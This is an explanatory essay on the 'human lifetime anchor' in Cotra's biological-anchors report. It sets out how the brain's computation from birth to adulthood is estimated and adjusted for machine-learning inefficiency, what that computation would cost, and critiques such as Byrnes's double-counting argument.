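# The Human Lifetime Anchor for Estimating the Training Compute of Transformative AI

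## What the human lifetime anchor is and what it is meant to estimate

The human lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It starts from the computation that one human brain performs as a person grows from an infant into a fully capable adult, roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included it as one of six hypotheses and gave it about 5% of the weight. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, wrote the report to help the foundation judge how soon transformative AI might arrive. In forecasting, an "anchor" is a known quantity that the forecaster starts from and then adjusts. Cotra's anchors are biological because she took them from brains,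 genomes and evolution.

The human lifetime anchor starts from the fact that a human brain knows very little at birth and after two or three decades can do science, run a company or write software. A brain has a finite size, so if its activity corresponds to some rate of computation, the total over those decades is also finite and can be estimated. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about the same amount. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, described this reasoning in a 2022 summary as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence.

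The anchor covers learning and takes the newborn brain as given. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained that developers would have to work out how to write down a baby's development algorithm, the procedure by which an infant brain turns experience into ability. They would not have to write down anything an adult knows, because the algorithm would learn it.

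### Units and machine-learning terms

Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 3.17 × 0.002. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of hardware or, more loosely, of a brain. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s needs a billion seconds, about 32 years, to perform 10^24 FLOP. A machine a thousand times faster needs under twelve days. The lifetime anchor concerns the amount, and an AI developer with enough hardware could perform that many operations far faster than a child's brain does.

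Figures like these are so large and uncertain that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24, or three orders of magnitude larger. An error of a factor of two matters little here. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the computation needed for training were spread over about 22 orders of magnitude.

The systems in question are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To run a network, a computer combines an input with the parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output. This is called a forward pass. In the simplest design, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass takes about two FLOP per parameter. Cotra gives a range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for typical networks. A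 language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes or produces about one token per pass.

Training is the search for good parameter values. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it as a massive amount of trial and error. The network starts in a random state and makes a guess about an example. The training program compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network will do better on similar examples. For a language model, the guess is usually which token comes next. This process repeats for an enormous number of examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released in mid-2020, on 300 billion tokens. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's early 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, puts the compute used in that run at about 10^23 FLOP. Almost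 all of that total comes from repetition, since a single pass uses comparatively little compute.

Training a model takes compute once, while running it takes compute each time somebody uses it. Forecasters who compared computers with brains used to consider only the compute needed for running. Cotra traced that tradition to the 1990s and to figures such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. These forecasters estimated the brain's speed in FLOP/s, projected the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a computer of that speed cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. The method tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer powerful enough to run a mind is no use without the program, and that finding the program also takes compute. Her anchors are guesses at how much compute that search takes, and the lifetime anchor is the lowest of them.

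### Transformative AI and the question Cotra asked

Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, whatever its design. To make the comparison with the Industrial Revolution concrete, she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow about ten times faster. At the time of the interview, the world economy was doubling roughly every 25 years, so it would instead double about every two and a half years. She wanted a definition that didn't depend on whether the system was one program or many, or whether it had feelings.

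An economic effect can't be measured in FLOP, so Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a stand-in, which she calls a transformative model. This is a single trained network that would bring about the economic effect if many copies of it were used everywhere. She pictured a virtual human, able to do remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a model would be sufficient and perhaps slightly more than necessary, because a real one could have gaps in some abilities and exceed people in others. The comparison with a human upbringing depends on this choice of target, because one brain's first three decades would be an odd yardstick for a narrow tool or a mind far beyond any person's.

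Transformative AI could arrive earlier or later than the date when someone can afford to train a single large transformative model. A collection of specialised models, combined with ordinary programming, might transform the economy first. Or developers might be able to afford the computation but still lack the data and training environments to use it. Cotra pointed out both possibilities to Filan.

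Even for a fixed target, the computation required falls as algorithms improve. Cotra therefore held the algorithms constant. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had about two to five years to work out the design and had the data they needed. A training run in 2026 uses methods that researchers did not have in 2020, so its raw FLOP count is not directly comparable to a 2020 requirement.

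To turn a compute requirement into a date, Cotra separately forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, later gave the resulting median as about 2050. That date now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to the forecast of algorithmic progress, because efficiency grew by about 200% a year and Cotra had expected about 30%. The lifetime anchor played no part in that mistake, so the accuracy of the date is weak evidence for or against the anchor.

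When Cotra released the draft in September 2020, she warned in her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had focused on the structure of the framework and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### The six hypotheses

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest training requirement of the six, with a median of about 10^27 FLOP after Cotra raises the raw figure of 10^24 to account for the inefficiency of machine learning. For the three neural network hypotheses, Cotra assumes a model that takes about ten times as much computation to run as the brain, and uses data from existing networks to estimate how much training it needs. The medians run from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on whether the model must act for seconds, hours or years before anyone can tell if it did well. The genome anchor uses the same method but limits the model to as many parameters as there are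 bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The evolution anchor gives the highest requirement, about 10^41 FLOP, which is Cotra's estimate of the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared.

The evolution figure is seventeen orders of magnitude larger than the raw lifetime figure, although both estimate what it took to "train" a human brain. The lifetime count starts at birth, on the assumption that researchers can, with little or no computation, supply something as good as a newborn's ability to learn. The evolution count starts much earlier because researchers would have to repeat the search that produced that ability, which natural selection ran over hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. Cotra described the genome anchor to Filan as an intermediate case, in which researchers still have to search but can do so much more efficiently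 than evolution did.

### Three uses of the lifetime figure

People can cite 10^24 FLOP in support of three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Cotra used the human lifetime anchor for a central estimate, in which the true requirement is near the human figure after a correction for how much worse machines are at learning. Under her probability distribution, if the hypothesis is right, there is a 50% chance that a thousand times the brain's computation, or less, would have been enough in 2020. Defending this estimate requires arguing that machine learning in 2020 was not too far below human efficiency. Evidence that the requirement is much larger or much smaller would count against the estimate.

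Others treat a human childhood as a lower bound on the computation that training could plausibly take. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who rejected Cotra's method, held something close to this view. When pressed, he placed the proper anchor for training somewhere between evolution, which represents blind chance, and a human childhood, which represents an intelligent learner making the most of what it meets. Karnofsky similarly defended the whole framework in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating the evolution figure at the other end of the range as a real upper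 bound. Defending 10^24 FLOP as a lower bound, rather than as an estimate, requires a reason to think that machines will not learn with less computation than brains do, and the fact that brains learn does not provide one.

The figure can also serve as proof that learning this efficient is possible, because at least one physical system, starting with what a newborn has, reached adult human ability on about 10^24 FLOP. This doesn't show when engineers will match that, or whether they will do so with anything like present methods. But if the estimate of the brain's speed is roughly right and engineers could supply the newborn's starting point, it does rule out the view that human-level learning inherently requires 10^30 FLOP or more.

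Let C(2020) be the computation that training a transformative model would have taken with 2020 methods, and let C(best) be what it would take with the best learning method that physics allows, given a starting point as good as a newborn's. The central estimate is that C(2020) ≈ k × 10^24, where k is the inefficiency factor, about 1,000 at Cotra's median. The lower bound is that C(2020) ≥ 10^24, and the proof of possibility is that C(best) ≤ 10^24. Both inequalities can be true because they describe different learners. A stronger lower bound, which said that no future method could ever beat the brain, would mean that C(best) ≥ 10^24. That would be consistent with the proof of possibility only if the brain were already the most efficient learner there could be.

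Cotra herself raised an objection to the lifetime anchor, telling Filan that models had always taken longer than humans to learn the same task and that the anchor would therefore require a real break from how machine learning works. This is a serious objection to the central estimate, since it suggests that the requirement is well above the human figure, perhaps by more than any modest correction would cover. It doesn't weaken the lower bound, because a requirement well above 10^24 is what one would expect if 10^24 were a floor. It also doesn't weaken the proof of possibility, because comparing machines unfavorably with humans already grants that humans learn that efficiently.

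### The steps of the estimate

The human lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed in FLOP/s by the number of seconds between birth and adulthood to get a raw figure. It then applies an inefficiency factor, a correction for the machine learning of 2020, to reach a guess at the compute needed to train transformative AI. Counting one brain's operations leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its structure and drives before birth, and the teaching of other people, without which it could never have learned some things in thirty years. Comparing the data that children and AI models learn from helps show how large the gap between them is. All of this bears on how much weight the hypothesis deserves beside its five rivals, and its prediction can also be compared with training runs since 2020. The argument about how efficient AI training could become uses the raw figure without the inefficiency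 factor.

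## Calculating the brain's computation from birth to adulthood

The raw lifetime figure is a rate multiplied by a duration. Cotra takes a human brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, and supposes that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Nearly all the uncertainty in the raw figure comes from the rate. The number of seconds is easy to check, but the rate is much harder to establish because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers and has no clock speed to look up.

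### What "enough to match the brain" means

Cotra took the rate from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed at under 10%.

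In a shorter account for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. You could count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that you need that many, because a better design might use far fewer.

So 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough. Carlsmith doesn't claim that neurons perform FLOP, or that some computer speed is uniquely "equivalent" to a brain. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, although in practice memory and data transfer often limit performance more than arithmetic speed does.

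If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain does, including learning, then 10^24 FLOP is enough for 32 years of it. This supports the claim that human-level learning is possible with 10^24 FLOP, but not the claim that it requires at least that much, because Carlsmith was not looking for a minimum. He was more convinced by the arguments that less than 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough than by the arguments that the brain needs more.

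### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith gives the most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

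In the simplest models, each time a spike arrives at a synapse, a computer adds the synapse's strength to a running total, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival in case the real effect is more complicated, and this gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. Across 10^11 neurons, that again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The high end would be enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of each neuron, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to regard that much detail as unnecessary.

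The total also has to cover learning, in which synapses strengthen or weaken with experience, new ones form and old ones disappear. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed to model these changes plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of them happen slowly compared with spikes, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. The lifetime anchor depends heavily on this part of his estimate because it is meant to measure learning, which an estimate for running an adult brain alone would leave out.

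Brains have other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, local electric fields, and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may matter for thinking, but he doesn't expect them to add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s lies in the middle of the resulting range, counting in orders of magnitude.

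### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already partly do. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His low and high cases run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. These results agree well with the estimate from counting spikes, but Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", so the agreement is only weak support.

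Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, are less consistent. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain from Moravec's estimate, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the neural networks. Carlsmith takes the higher range as weak evidence that his own range is too low, but he suspects that the networks use much more computation than the retina's job requires.

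Physics may limit how much computation the brain can perform. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and computer arithmetic erases bits. The brain runs on about 20 watts. With that power, an ideal computer could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased only one bit, or about 10^19 FLOP/s if each erased as many bits as the multiplier circuits in ordinary chips do. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, which could in theory compute in ways that erase very few bits, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the computation needed to match the brain is far below it.

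Another method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a chip that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain's signal traffic with that of supercomputers and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions both figures but did not check them.

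Most of these estimates overlap with the range of 10^13 to 10^17, but they all depend on guesses about which details of the brain matter. Carlsmith describes an experiment that shows how hard this is to know. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a simple chip in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed some structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processed information. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

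### How much the length of childhood matters

The duration is also uncertain, but it has little effect on the estimate. Cotra considered starting at conception, when the genes begin to direct the building of a brain, but decided it would make no material difference. Including nine months of pregnancy adds about 2% to the total, and stopping at age 18 instead of 32 lowers it by 44%.

Cotra counts every second, including sleep, which seems right for a total of computation because neurons continue to fire during sleep. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) counts only 16 hours a day over 30 years, but to estimate how much data reaches the brain through the senses. Leaving sleep out of the computation would reduce the total by a third. Also stopping at age 18 would give about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half an order of magnitude below Cotra's figure.

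Cotra also uses one rate for the whole period, as if a newborn's brain computed as fast as an adult's. This assumption, too, has little effect on the total, which would fall by about 16% if a child's brain ran at half the adult rate for the first ten years.

The table gives the raw lifetime figure for two durations and for the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range.

| Brain's rate | Birth to 18 years | Birth to 32 years |
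|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The estimate depends far more on the assumed rate of the brain's computation, which changes it by a factor of 10,000, than on the age chosen for adulthood, which changes it by less than a factor of two. The raw lifetime figure is more accurately given as a range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, with 10^24 as a central guess.

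### The argument that neurons do much more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think even the top of that range is far too low. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which makes a lifetime about 10^30 FLOP. They think the lifetime anchor is probably the right one of Cotra's six, but they object to her estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, particularly to treating each firing of a synapse as a single operation.

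Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, in part, that a real neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. They cite work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the brain's outer layer (the cerebral cortex). The network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters. For this reason, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the estimate by about three orders of magnitude.

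They add two more orders of magnitude because neurons also compute when they don't fire. A neuron that fires once a second has about 100 chances to fire in that second, and it has to process its inputs at each one. They argue that counting only the spikes is like measuring the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

This second point is a fair criticism of a calculation that counts one FLOP per spike and nothing else. It applies less to Carlsmith's range, which already includes compute for each neuron's decisions, whether or not it fires. It also doesn't change the estimate much by itself. If a computer updates each of 10^14 synapses 100 times a second, active or not, using one FLOP per update, the rate is 10^16 FLOP/s and the lifetime figure is 10^25 FLOP. That is a reasonable alternative to Cotra's figure, since AI chips usually compute every connection at every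 step, and it is still within Carlsmith's range.

The claim about complexity would make a much bigger difference. Carlsmith knew of an earlier version of the Beniaguev study and accepted that it could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. But the study shows only that a network of that size can imitate a neuron. A smaller one might do so too, and the brain might work just as well without some of the details that the network reproduces. The energy limit also counts against such high figures. At 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, the brain would be doing the equivalent of 10 to 100 times the arithmetic that an ideal computer could do on 20 watts with ordinary multiplier circuits.

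More recent research on single neurons gives some support to both sides. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes how much computation happens inside one cell. A neuron receives its inputs through branches called dendrites, which process signals differently depending on where and when they arrive. Some dendrites can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which a single unit in a simple artificial network can't do. Modelling a human pyramidal neuron took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

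Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that much simpler models describe most neurons well. The models assume that each input has a separate effect, with no special response to combinations of inputs, and they explained most of the variability in the activity of neurons from several brain regions and species. They are mathematically the same as a basic artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve.

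Both findings can be true, because a neuron may be capable of complicated responses but seldom produce them. In that case a computer could reproduce most of what neurons do with about one FLOP per spike at each synapse, and Cotra's rate would seem reasonable or even higher than necessary. But the variability that Lynn's models leave unexplained could be important for thought, so the result doesn't settle whether Cotra's rate is high enough.

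An AI developer needs to match what neurons achieve together, not copy the neurons themselves. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) examines whether a network with a limited number of parameters performs better with many simple neurons or fewer complex ones. Its artificial neurons have adjustable complexity, ranging from simple units with two memory variables to units more complex than a cortical neuron. If many simple neurons work better, the complexity of real neurons will be a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs.

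### How long 10^24 FLOP takes and what it costs

Cotra's report implies a price of about $10 million for 10^24 FLOP in 2019. She estimated that training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, cost about $1 million for 10^23 FLOP. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* takes a 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar from the same report, which also gives $10 million for 10^24 FLOP.

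Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give about 10^15 useful FLOP/s as an optimistic average for the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Cotra estimates the same rate for the brain, so a single H100 would also need 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If 10,000 H100s worked together with no loss of efficiency, they would need 28 hours.

Performing 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October 2026 prices of $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices, the computation costs between $760,000 and $980,000, or between $1.5 million and $2 million if the chips ran at half the assumed speed. The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of between 5 and 13 since 2019. This roughly matches the trend used in *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, in which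 a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation each year. Six years of that trend would reduce a cost of $10 million to about $1.9 million.

High demand for chips has kept the price from falling further. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in early 2026 with high prices and almost nothing available to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips on offer also changed. Newer chips are faster, but they don't necessarily make computation cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. That is about three and a half times the October transaction price of an H100, so a B200 has to do at least three and a half times as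 much useful work to be the better buy.

These prices are all for the raw figure, before Cotra multiplies it by about a thousand to account for machine learning's inefficiency. They also assume that her estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is right. At the H100 transaction price, the computation of a human lifetime costs less than $10,000 if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s and about $76 million if it runs at 10^17. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, it costs about $760 billion.

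## Adjusting the figure for less efficient machine learning

Cotra's inefficiency factor is her estimate of how many times more computation 2020 machine learning would need than a brain to learn the same abilities. Multiplying the raw figure of 10^24 FLOP by the factor's median of about 1,000 gives 10^27 FLOP.

Cotra applies only a tenfold penalty to the brain's rate for running a finished model, which gives 10^16 FLOP/s. She offers four reasons for a larger penalty on training.

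### Cotra's four reasons

Existing models had already learned from far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Cotra measures this experience in subjective seconds, each being the amount of data a person can take in during one second. A person reading at normal speed would need about 100 billion seconds to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years without sleep. She estimates 200 lifetimes for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and 10,000 for AlphaStar, or about 320,000 years of StarCraft. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra thought a transformative model was unlikely to need much less data.

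GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of text, but with only about a tenth of the computation of one human lifetime. Its training run of about 10^23 FLOP comes to roughly 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's rate for the brain. The extra data would push training compute above that of a human lifetime only for a much larger model. If a model used 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, Cotra's figure for the brain, then 100 to 10,000 lifetimes of data would take 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, or 100 to 10,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Cotra's factor of 1,000 is in the middle of that range, although she doesn't derive it this way.

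Making a model larger also raises the cost of training twice. In Cotra's neural network hypotheses, the training requirement is a product of three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A larger model uses more FLOP per subjective second. It also has more parameters, and Cotra assumes that the number of data points needed for training rises with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. A model ten times larger therefore uses ten times as much compute per second of training and needs about 6.3 times as many data points, so its total training compute is about 63 times greater. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude.

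Her next reason is an analogy with other technologies. She likens the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a biological organ uses to run, and the FLOP of a whole childhood to the energy it takes to build the organ. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts for her. He found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. If training is more like manufacturing, its penalty should come from the higher range. The analogy is loose, since the energy needed to make a solar panel or a pump doesn't tell us how efficiently a program can learn.

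Finally, babies may be born with evolved priors, such as a rough grasp of faces or of how objects move. Cotra supposes for the sake of the lifetime hypothesis that researchers could give a model the same priors fairly easily, but even then it might take extra computation. Researchers might need trial runs to learn how to build them in, or the model might need extra learning at the start to match a newborn. Cotra doesn't estimate how much computation this would add.

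The four reasons overlap, so multiplying their penalties together would be a mistake. Existing models need so much data partly because data requirements grow with model size, which is also half of the argument about larger models. That argument also fits poorly with the lifetime hypothesis, in which total compute is estimated directly, without assuming a model size. Cotra borrows the link between size and data from her neural network hypotheses. All four reasons support an upward adjustment, and they make a factor well above 1 plausible for the methods of 2020. They don't support 1,000 in particular, and Cotra writes that she settled on it "somewhat arbitrarily".

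If Cotra's trend in data requirements holds, a factor of 1,000 is lenient. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would use 10^27 FLOP in 10^11 subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes. That is as much experience as GPT-3 had, but the model takes about 10,000 times as much compute to run. On the trend, it should need far more experience, which is a large part of why even the lowest median among Cotra's neural network hypotheses is 10^31 FLOP.

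### The distribution around the median

Cotra's estimate is a probability distribution, which she builds by multiplying three things:

training FLOP = (distribution for the brain's FLOP/s) × 10^9 seconds × (distribution for the inefficiency factor)

She models the factor with a skewed log-normal distribution, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve with a longer tail towards high values. The median is about three orders of magnitude, and the standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude. The longer tail means that if 1,000 times the computation of a human upbringing isn't enough, researchers might need vastly more.

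With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, a normal distribution would put about two thirds of the probability on factors between 0.01 and 100 million. The skew shortens the lower side and stretches the upper one, but the distribution still leaves some chance that machines learn with less computation than people do. A factor of 100 million gives 10^32 FLOP, which is above the median of the short-horizon neural network hypothesis. Uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s adds little to the spread. If it had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and were independent of the uncertainty about the factor, the combined standard deviation would be √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 orders of magnitude.

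Cotra chose the spread to fit her beliefs about algorithmic progress, the part of her model she had studied least. Astral Codex Ten quotes her saying so and traces her forecast mainly to one study of image recognition. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI.

Her inefficiency factor therefore applies to 2020 and should shrink as algorithms improve. A thousandfold disadvantage would take about 26 years to disappear at the 30% annual improvement she expected, or a little over six years at the 200% that Astral Codex Ten reports. Both timescales assume that improvements measured on existing models would carry over to a transformative one.

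### Why some summaries give 10^28 FLOP

Summaries of Cotra's report give the lifetime anchor a median of either 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. Her 10^27 figure is the median of the distribution described above, and her 10^28 figure is the median after she cuts off values she considers too low to be believable.

Cotra's original distribution gave a substantial chance that AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019 at about 10^23 FLOP, used enough computation to train a transformative model. She doubted this because companies could easily have afforded a run of that size, but none had produced a transformative model. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero. She reduced the probability by progressively smaller amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and left it unchanged above 10^27.

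This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, all of it from below the old median. Cotra then scales up the remaining 70% to total 100%. The new median has 35% of the original distribution above it, so it falls at the old 65th percentile, which is about 10^28 FLOP. The assumptions about the brain and the efficiency of learning stay the same, so the increase comes only from the cut and rescaling.

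Summaries can easily omit these steps. Epoch AI writes that plugging in the brain's FLOP/s suggests about 10^27 FLOP, and then gives 10^28 as the final median, but reaching 10^27 also requires the inefficiency factor. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* repeats both numbers after an example with 86 billion neurons that each perform 1,000 operations a second. Over 32 years, that example comes to about 9 × 10^22 operations, which is more than 10,000 times smaller than 10^27.

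Epoch AI's direct approach interactive model, which estimates training requirements in a different way, makes the same kind of cut. It lowers the probability of requirements around 10^25 FLOP because developers had trained a model of that size without getting transformative AI. Such a cut makes sense in a forecast, but 10^27 FLOP is more useful for comparing machine learning with a human upbringing because it excludes evidence about what companies had built by 2020.

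### Byrnes's argument that the penalty is counted twice

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the factor should be far below 1. He made the case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), starting from four assumptions:

- Human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, which he calls its "secret sauce".
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and not just a different design of one.
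- People could understand the algorithm, but nobody knows yet how it works.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

Byrnes doesn't fully believe these assumptions and offers no evidence for them. When a reader objected that most of the argument depended on them, he replied that he was only claiming that the conclusion follows if they are true. He also acknowledges that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them.

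Byrnes mainly objects to the comparison with manufacturing. He argues that Carlsmith's estimate already accounts for any inefficiency in moving from biology to silicon, since it is in computer operations and Cotra costs those operations at the prices of real chips. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human inventions are worse than natural ones would count the inefficiency twice.

Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. On his figure for supercomputers, 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would be absurd to multiply this by another 1,000, on the grounds that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones, and conclude that the machine draws 200 megawatts. A commenter pointed out that an Nvidia A100 chip can perform over 10^15 simple operations a second on 250 watts, and Byrnes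 added a correction to the post. That chip draws only about 12 times as much power as the brain, but it would still be wrong to apply the general penalty as well.

Byrnes then argues that 10^15 FLOP/s is too high a starting point. A computer that simulates neurons running a learning algorithm has a factor of 1 by definition, but one that runs the algorithm directly should need much less compute. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which takes nanoseconds if the laptop does it directly and far longer if it simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only send a wave of activity around a loop, and a programmer can replace one with a single line of code for a sine wave. He expects the first versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, and his guess of a factor far below 1 is for a few years later.

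In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes puts the saving from writing the algorithm directly at perhaps a factor of 100, but says he has no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added an example from emulators, programs that let a computer run games written for another machine. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Inexact emulators played its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock about 120 times faster.

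The example shows how much computation unnecessary detail can add, but even the less demanding emulators needed a faster clock than the console had. It is also unclear how much unnecessary detail the 10^15 FLOP/s figure includes. Carlsmith's estimate already leaves out most of a neuron's chemistry, so it may already reflect part of the reduction that Byrnes expects.

### How much of Cotra's case he answers

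Byrnes's argument is strongest against the comparison with manufacturing. If that comparison is about how wasteful hardware is, the conversion into FLOP already accounts for the waste. Cotra could reply that she meant it more broadly, as evidence that human designs in general lag behind natural ones, including designs for learning. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't account for that lag, because he asked how much computation would be enough given the right software. But Cotra would then need a reason to think that learning algorithms lag by about as much as physical inventions do, and she doesn't give one.

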